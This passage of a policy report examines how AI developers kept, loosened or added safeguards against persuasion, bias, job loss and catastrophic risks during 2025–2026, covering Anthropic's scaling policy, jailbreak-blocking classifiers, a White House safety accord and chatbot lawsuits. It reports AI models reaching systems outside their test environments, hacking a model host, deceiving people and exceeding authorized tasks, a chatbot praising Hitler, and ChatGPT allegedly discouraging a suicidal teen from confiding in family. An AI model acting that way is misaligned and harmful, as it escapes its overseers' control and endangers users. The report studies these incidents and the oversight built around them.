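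These results make OpenAI's decision look better than its critics expected, at least for the models of 2026. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power seen in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. But OpenAI could not have known this in April 2025, and its stated reason did not depend on it. The studies also measured opinions averaged over many people, so they can't rule out serious harm to a few, such as a lonely user whom a chatbot talks into a bad investment.

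### Fairness tests and "woke AI"

Since before 2025, developers have commonly tested for discrimination with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ. It describes a situation involving, say, a grandfather and his grandson, and asks which one is forgetful. If the description doesn't include the answer, an unbiased model should respond that it can't be determined. A second version includes the answer, to test whether the model uses it instead of relying on the stereotype.

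| Company | Published before 2025 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | BBQ scores for o1 | BBQ scores for GPT-5, in August |
| Anthropic | BBQ scores for Claude 3 | BBQ scores for Claude Opus 4.5, in November |
| Google | BBQ among the tests for the first Gemini models | General safety, tone and refusal scores for Gemini 3 Pro, with no separate score for stereotyping |
| Meta | Comparison of Llama 2's tone toward different races and sexes | Llama 4 announcement that discussed bias only as political slant |

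OpenAI and Anthropic published these scores both before and after the July 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing, which is evidence that they didn't simply cut this work. Google and Meta published less about discrimination than they once had, but their reports came far apart, and both companies may have changed course before Trump took office. Google's reports had also been getting shorter in general. The published reports don't show what the companies tested privately.

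BBQ is also inexpensive to run, and by May 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was answering more than 99% of its ambiguous questions correctly. A company can therefore keep publishing a nearly perfect score without doing much new work on discrimination. BBQ results don't affect a launch the way hacking tests do in OpenAI's framework, where a high rating means the company must have strong safeguards before release. This difference existed before 2025, so official doubt did not cause it.

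Companies meanwhile published several tests of political bias:

- In April 2025 Meta said leading models had historically leaned left. It reported that Llama 4 refused to answer on debated topics less than 2% of the time, down from 7% for an earlier model.
- In October OpenAI described a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, some neutral and some politically charged. It looked for answers that gave the model's own opinion, covered only one side or dismissed the user's view. OpenAI said GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any.
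- In November Anthropic published a test of 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same help from opposite political sides. One user might want an essay in favor of a policy and the other an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

The companies wrote these tests themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic used their own models to grade the answers. Anthropic released its test so that others could repeat it.

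The July order gave companies a reason to publish such results, because it let them show compliance by disclosing evaluations and the instructions they give their models. But Meta's announcement came three months before the order. Anthropic had reported a political bias test in May, and said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. So the order probably did more to encourage publication than to start the work. Meta also had a legal reason to consider political bias. In August 2025 it settled a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its chatbot had made about him, and agreed to take his advice on the issue.

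OpenAI and Anthropic added political tests to their old fairness tests. Meta changed its published meaning of "bias" from race and sex to politics, which looks more like relabeling, or a move to another harm, than an addition. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta's staff also switched to working on political bias.

Evidence supports officials' concern about political slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate answers from 24 models, and both Republicans and Democrats saw a leftward slant in most of the leading ones. But correcting for slant can go wrong. In July 2025 xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction and apologized.

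The evidence on discrimination is mixed. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested language models that rank résumés and found that the models favored names associated with white people in 85% of cases. Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave newer chatbots realistic hiring tasks and found that they favored Black and female applicants over equally qualified white and male ones by up to 12 percentage points. The second result supports officials' suspicion that companies had overcorrected. It is also a reason to test more for discrimination, since bias against either group is unfair and the BBQ benchmark did not reveal this one.

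### Job loss

AI developers had few safeguards against job loss that they could cut. A company could delay products that replace workers, pay for retraining, or measure the effects on jobs so that governments can prepare. Delaying products would cost a great deal in sales. Retraining and measurement are cheap for companies of this size, and several expanded both in 2025, while Vance was insisting that AI would never replace human beings.

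Anthropic began its Economic Index, a series of reports on which work tasks people use Claude for, on February 10, 2025, the day before Vance's speech in Paris. In May, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The next month, the company started a grant program for outside research on AI and the economy. Amodei was contradicting officials in public, which suggests their doubt didn't silence Anthropic.

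OpenAI had studied AI's effect on work before officials dismissed it. In 2023, its researchers helped estimate that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks done by 80% of American workers. In September 2025, it published a test of real tasks from 44 occupations, in which experts judged the best model's work to be as good as or better than a professional's in almost half of the comparisons. It also promised to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. By June 2026, it listed "workforce and economic transition" among its policy priorities (OpenAI, 2026).

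A company can publish a lot of research and still withhold unfavorable findings. *WIRED* reported in December 2025 that an economist had left OpenAI after complaining that its economic research was turning into advocacy. According to the magazine, the company had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. OpenAI disputed this. If the complaint was right, the company's commercial interest in good news is enough to explain the shift, without any influence from official skepticism.

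Microsoft promised schools, colleges and nonprofits $4 billion in money and technology over five years, aiming to help 20 million people earn a credential in AI skills. Such training pleased officials who denied that jobs would disappear, because it treats AI as a tool workers should learn. It also creates customers, so companies had reason to fund it whether or not they expected mass unemployment. Their spending on it is therefore weak evidence of how seriously they took that danger.

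When Vance spoke, there was little sign of mass job loss. The first strong warning came that August, when Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Two months later, Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the labor market as a whole. Both findings can be right, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. Companies had reason to keep measuring AI's effect on jobs, but the evidence did not yet show that they needed expensive safeguards.

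### What outside measures can add

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades developers on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on society. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Meta dropped from 60 to 31. The timing fits a retreat after the change of government, but part of the fall comes from tougher questions and the addition of companies that disclose little, such as xAI. The index also measures disclosure rather than safeguards, and its overall score doesn't show whether a company became more secretive only about discrimination or about cyberattacks too.

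The responsible AI chapter of Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*, a yearly survey of the field, found that almost all leading developers publish their scores on capability tests, but their reporting on safety and fairness tests is patchy. Earlier editions also criticized patchy reporting, so it is weak evidence of a change in 2025.

Some of the best-known cuts to teams that worked on fairness came before officials began to doubt the harm of discrimination by AI, when the Biden administration was treating it as serious. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of its members to generative AI work.

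No major AI developer publishes yearly staff or spending figures for its work on discrimination, persuasion or job loss. The available evidence is a few discrimination test scores from before and after 2025, a clear change in OpenAI's written policy on persuasion and, for job loss, only announcements, most of them too recent to compare with anything earlier.

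## What happened to safeguards against catastrophic AI risks?

Since early 2025, leading AI companies have loosened some of their written promises about catastrophic risks, which are dangers on the scale of a man-made plague or an AI system that escapes human control. But they have also added safeguards against those dangers, and in 2026 they paused training and shelved a model due for release.

US officials agreed that AI could help people make biological weapons or break into computer systems, but in speeches they mocked the fear of losing control of AI. One company's policy can cover all three risks, so readers can check whether the company treated loss of control, the risk officials doubted, worse than the other two.

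### How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, says the policy was the first frontier safety framework and that eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026.

The policy concerned models that did not exist yet, so Anthropic wrote its promises as conditions:

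1. Anthropic names an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon.
2. It tests new models for that ability.
3. If a model has the ability, Anthropic applies a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL).
4. If Anthropic can't put those safeguards in place, it stops developing the model or doesn't release it.

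ASL-3, the level for models that could help amateurs with chemical or biological weapons, combines filters that block dangerous answers with security against theft of the model. Anthropic (2026) says it left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet tell what such capable models would need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

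That commitment had an exception in a footnote. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic would also urge the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund say that many people still believed the promise to pause was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

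### What version 3 gave up and added

Version 3 took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves several former promises into the second group.

| Subject | Before version 3 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to stop if safeguards fell short | Promise to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched |
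| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | The same safeguards or better |
| Theft of models by foreign governments | Stronger security required at higher levels of ability | Stronger security recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Written case that the risk is acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Specific safety goals, once a model could compress two years of AI progress into one |
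| Reports on risk | Mostly about individual models | Also an assessment of overall risk every three to six months |

The new Risk Reports are the most useful addition. They cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if those models pose significantly more risk than its public ones, and Anthropic must explain in them why it went ahead. If the explanation relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board.

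Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself. In April 2026 it reported that it had achieved two of them, including one to launch experimental research on protecting its models from theft. It also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3 itself required such a review only for a highly capable model whose public report left out important information. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the same main parts.

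Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to prefer it to keeping a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. They still worry that it makes the release of an unacceptably dangerous model more likely. A report admitting high risk would get less attention than a company that breaks a public promise to pause, or one that keeps it and so signals at its own expense that the danger is real. They also fear that other companies will use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without copying the new reports.

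The changes to the list of dangers don't follow official opinion. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with references to hacking, which US officials took seriously. It added "high-stakes sabotage", the danger that an AI system inside a company could tamper with the training or testing of its successors. This is a form of losing control of AI, the harm that officials had mocked. Anthropic still guarded against hacking, and less than two months later it restricted access to Claude Mythos because of the model's hacking ability.

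### How much did the political climate matter?

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy: ambiguous test results, "an anti-regulatory political climate", and safeguards that no company could put in place alone.

The tests had become hard to interpret. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the models are safe, but passing doesn't prove that they would help someone make a weapon. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more capable models are available by the end. This uncertainty weakened Anthropic's case for persuading others to act. But it is a poor reason to drop a promise to pause, because under the old policy Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure.

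The third reason is stronger. Anthropic quotes a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, according to which stopping the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If a company can't stop these hackers, it can't keep a promise to do so, whatever officials believe. But officials who feared the theft of powerful models could offer that help, so this reason also depends partly on politics.

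Anthropic says that governments now put competitiveness and economic growth first and that talk of safety has not gained traction at the federal level. Its complaint is about a lack of rules, and officials can refuse to write rules without doubting the harm. The lack of rules matters because developers compete. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that a "collective action problem" drove the change. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, the careless ones set the pace.

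Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one stops, the total risk falls from about 10% to about 8%, while that company gives up its sales and influence. If a less careful rival takes over its customers, the risk may not fall at all. A law that bound all five would remove most of this competitive problem. Official skepticism didn't create the problem, but it made it harder to solve by making such a law less likely.

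The dates support that reading. Anthropic widened its exception for cases where rivals were careless in October 2024, when Joe Biden's order on AI was still in force and federal officials acknowledged the danger. By 2026, there was less hope that a law would arrive before the most expensive commitments took effect. Competition and cost would probably have forced a revision eventually under a friendlier government too, though the revision might have been later or smaller.

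Anthropic also has an interest in blaming circumstances, since a pause would have cost it a great deal of revenue. Williams and Freund point out that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for it. They also list low-cost promises Anthropic could have made no matter what its rivals did, such as a minimum staff or budget for its roadmap goals. The political climate doesn't explain why it left those out.

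The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The company could therefore have technically kept its promise by being slow to recognize danger.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had written competition into its own framework ten months earlier. Under the version of April 2025, it may relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI sets itself four conditions:

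- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The third condition may not restrain OpenAI much. Once a rival's model will help anybody make a weapon, a second model that does the same adds less to the total danger, so the company could justify a large reduction in its safeguards. The fourth condition matters more because it seems to keep OpenAI's safeguards at least somewhat stronger than the careless rival's. The public notice would give governments and customers a chance to object, although perhaps only after OpenAI had reduced its safeguards.

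Such a clause makes a company's policy depend partly on the least careful leading developer. It also limits what the company can lose by being careful, which may be why OpenAI was willing to keep strict requirements for the normal case. The clause appeared two months after Vice President Vance's Paris speech, but it applies to biological weapons and hacking as well as to self-improving AI. If OpenAI had wanted to follow official opinion, it would have had more reason to relax only the requirements for self-improving AI.

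### The filters of May 2025

In May 2025, while its written promises were becoming more conditional, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, its most expensive safeguards yet. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule that out.

The main protection is a pair of classifiers, smaller AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers and block content that could help with chemical or biological weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested an early version against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and led it to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

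Later versions of the filters were cheaper. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put their cost at close to 5% of the expense of running some models. He added that companies weren't required to keep such filters, and worried that rivals would remove them to save money. The cost model predicts the same danger, because the expense recurs every day and customers can't easily see what they get for it.

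Anthropic nevertheless kept the filters, and version 3 commits it to maintaining them. OpenAI turned on comparable safeguards in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web. US officials accepted the danger of biological weapons, so both decisions fit the prediction that companies protect against harms that officials accept as real. But officials had not asked AI developers for filters, and Anthropic had promised them in 2023, before the change of government. The old policy was partly responsible for the safeguards, since Anthropic says that having to meet the ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop better classifiers.

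Anthropic narrowed its security promise at almost the same time. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. This was a real concession, because an employee with unusual access and skill is one of the more plausible thieves of model weights. It also allowed Anthropic to say that it met its own standard on the day of the launch.

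### Two pauses, a shelved model and a late training run

By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

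From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that it now runs frontier training without live internet access and continually uses its strongest models to look for holes in the containment. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

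In the same weeks, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) adds that, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision may have cost it only weeks of sales.

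On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

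Anthropic was now delaying, even though it had dropped its implied promise to pause nine months earlier. Anyone who had used version 3 to predict the company's behavior would have been wrong, at least for the rest of that year.

The benefit to the world may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of that time. Such a small effect isn't surprising if other developers keep going and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research. But the estimate covers only how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the time to fix its security, the next model could be harder to steal or misuse even if it arrives only slightly later.

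Companies made all of these decisions under a president who had played down the need for new guardrails in mid-September. The decisions were costly, and federal law did not require them. Officials' doubts about this harm clearly did not stop companies from spending money to prevent it.

Companies had commercial as well as ethical reasons for these measures, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. OpenAI also had to repair containment that arguably should have been stronger from the start. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing.

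The threat of regulation was also greater than the president's remarks suggested. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Senators were discussing binding rules, and elections were due in November.

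### Four commitments at the White House

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed a two-page accord on safety. It calls for four layers of control over frontier models, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies also try to keep models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
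2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The June order on early government testing had treated hacking as something people do with AI. When Trump later signed a text that addressed alignment and models that break into systems on their own, he moved closer to accepting loss of control as a harm, though he still rejected regulation as the remedy.

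The accord carries no penalties. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start.

Nor did it have any deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

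| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying |

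The companies must hire auditors within four weeks, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Suitable auditors may also be hard to find. In February, Anthropic said there were no well-established organizations or procedures for outside reviews of its Risk Reports.

On paper, the accord is stronger than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which took about sixteen years to make outside certification mandatory. It is weaker than the system in nuclear power, where the industry's own inspectors could pass a bad result to a regulator with the power to shut a plant. An AI auditor who finds a dangerous model will report to a committee of the company's board, and the accord provides no further step if the board does nothing.

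Another weakness of the accord is that Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign it. In the experiments on voluntary programs described earlier, modest promises reduced people's support for regulation only when nearly the whole industry had joined, so the accord may not satisfy voters or Congress for long.

### The bills that stalled

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner said he would keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the election.

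Cruz was working on a different bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Negotiators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, known as a "duty of care", according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

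Those talks had already stalled when the executives arrived at the White House. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that no committee would act before the election because the two parties still disagreed about the text. So the signing itself didn't stop the bill, although senators may have known an accord was coming. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who led a third effort, were also seeking a vote that month.

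By early December, members of Congress had put forward stricter proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It could also limit how fast a company's models improve.
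- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organizations to check companies.

None of them is law, and Trump opposes federal legislation. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. But Democrats will take control of Congress in January, so a company planning for the next few years has more reason to expect binding rules than it had when Anthropic wrote version 3. The December deadlines may be partly an attempt to get ahead of such rules, as the theory of self-regulation predicts when the threat of a law is moderate.

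### Staff, spending and grades

The best spending figure is still Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute during one week in July 2026. Gan estimated that customers use at most 27 to 38% of Anthropic's compute. If they use that much and research uses all the rest, safety research takes about 4% of the company's total compute. Filters that use 5% as much compute as serving customers would add another 1 to 2%. The sum of 5 to 6% is only a rough indication of scale, because these figures come from different months and the filter figure applies only to some models.

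In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to AI safety work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that the safety team meant to use this compute never received it and that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, estimated that the number of staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. This happened while the Biden administration was taking such risks seriously, so official skepticism can't have been the cause.

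Staffing data are a little better for the whole field than for single companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) counted roughly 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety worldwide. This figure includes people at universities and nonprofits, and it depends on which teams are considered to be doing safety work.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index began in December 2024, just before Trump returned to office, so its early editions allow a crude comparison over time:

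| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C |

The three leading companies' grades rose during the first year of official skepticism. But the institute changed its questions between editions, and a company can raise its grade by disclosing more about what it already does. The institute also expanded its coverage from six companies in 2024 to nine in the 2026 edition, so averages across the whole index aren't comparable. In 2025, no company earned more than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe, the part of the index closest to loss of control.

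These figures are too broad to complete the main comparison. Anthropic's 6% covers all safety research, and the overall grades combine work on weapons, hacking and loss of control. A company could have moved half its safety researchers from loss of control to biological weapons after January 2025 without changing either figure.

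## What keeps safeguards in place when national officials do not ask for them?

A company whose national government does not ask for a safeguard may still face pressure from courts, state and foreign governments, insurers, customers and its own staff. In the cost model, each can raise the cost of going without the safeguard. But national officials can weaken most of these pressures, and US officials have tried to do so since 2025.

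### A drug label that the FDA had approved

In April 2000, a clinic treated Diana Levine, a professional musician with a migraine, by injecting the nausea drug Phenergan directly into a vein, a method called "IV push". Some of the drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. Phenergan's label warned of gangrene but did not tell clinicians to use a drip instead, which almost eliminates the risk. A Vermont jury found that the manufacturer, Wyeth, had failed to warn adequately and set damages at $7.4 million.

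Wyeth replied that because the FDA had approved the label, federal law should override Levine's state-law claim, a defense called federal preemption. The Supreme Court rejected that defense 6–3 in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Justice Stevens pointed out in the Court's opinion that FDA rules let manufacturers strengthen a warning without waiting for approval. Wyeth had reason to do so, because Phenergan injections had led to at least 20 similar amputations since the 1960s.

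The FDA itself opposed suits like Levine's, and in 2006 it had declared that they threatened its role. Stevens gave this little weight because it was the agency's opinion, not a regulation with legal force. A drug maker therefore can't rely on a regulator's general view that its warnings are good enough. In 2019 the Court explained that a company would be protected only if it had told the FDA everything relevant about the danger and the agency had refused to allow the warning. An official's speech playing down the danger would not meet that test.

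Courts are slow, however. Wyeth learned of the first amputation in 1967, and the FDA did not require a boxed warning about the injection method until September 2009. A manager who expects to change jobs in five years has little reason to worry about a verdict four decades away. Generic drug makers mostly escape such suits because they must copy the original label.

Warnings can also do harm. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported Wyeth, says in *Wyeth v. Levine* that its brief gave several examples of bad effects from "overwarning". FDA officials now say much the same about the old boxed warnings on hormone treatments for menopause.

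### Deaths linked to chatbots

AI companies face similar claims. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had killed himself, sued Character.AI, which makes an app for talking with invented characters. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025 and accepted that the law could treat the app as a product. The company settled in January 2026.

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They said OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied that Adam had violated its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

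Both companies added safeguards after the suits:

| Company | Date | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | December 2024 | A separate, more restricted model for teenagers |
| Character.AI | November 2025 | No open-ended chats for users under 18, with checks on age |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | Parental controls, including alerts if a teenager seems to be in acute distress |
| OpenAI | January 2026 | Software that estimates a user's age and applies teenage settings when unsure |

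Some of these safeguards were costly. Character.AI stopped offering its main product to minors, who by the company's account made up less than 10% of its users. OpenAI's parental controls are weaker because a teenager must agree to link accounts with a parent and can later unlink them, although OpenAI notifies the parent.

The suits have continued. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A couple has also sued, blaming ChatGPT for a schedule that took their daughter off her epilepsy medicine (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

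OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If one in 10,000 of them led to a suit that cost OpenAI $5 million, the total would be $600 million. But among so many people in distress, some would die whatever a chatbot told them, and no one can prove from a chat log that a particular person would otherwise have lived.

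The timing suggests that the suits mattered, because OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the Raines sued. But OpenAI was also under pressure from government. The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots that September, and in October California passed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users. Officials of both parties accepted that this harm was real, so the chatbot cases can't show whether lawsuits alone would protect people from a harm that officials doubt.

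Liability is less effective at protecting people who never used the product. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. If courts agree, companies will face less legal risk from harm to strangers than from harm to customers.

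Even if the courts worked perfectly, liability would give a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a disaster caused $5 trillion in damage and the company responsible was worth $1 trillion, it could pay for at most a fifth of the damage.

### California, New York and the European Union

State and foreign laws can require a safeguard before anyone gets hurt. Three sets of rules now apply, or soon will, to frontier AI companies:

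| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Legal duties since August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with the most duties for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Largely the same companies | Companies that sign, though the EU's AI Act binds all developers whose most capable models are on sale there |
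| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model | Similar, with a new state office to oversee companies | Assess four serious risks, reduce them, and report to EU regulators |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

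SB 53 covers loss of control, the danger that US officials mocked in speeches. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and so contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report such dangers.

California's law makes some voluntary promises binding, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation. The law doesn't set how strict a framework must be, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, as websites could under the FTC's 2001 privacy policy. The company must still publish any major change to its framework and explain it within 30 days.

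New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to that of California's law.

The EU can impose much larger fines. A developer with $50 billion in sales could owe $1.5 billion. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act and show that it complies in some other way.

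Companies apply some of these rules everywhere and others only where they must. Developers usually sell the same model in many countries, so when they test it for one regulator, they learn about the model that everyone uses. They can more easily limit written commitments to particular jurisdictions. OpenAI, for example, covers manipulation in the framework it wrote for California and the EU, but not in its main one. Companies can also restrict features by location. In January 2026, after the chatbot Grok had produced sexualized pictures of real people, xAI said it would block users from making images of real people in revealing clothes wherever such images are illegal.

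### Four carmakers decline a rollback

American carmakers faced a similar choice in 2019, when the Trump administration planned to weaken limits on greenhouse gases from cars. That July, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen, which together sold about 30% of new cars in the country, agreed with California to cut emissions faster than Washington would require:

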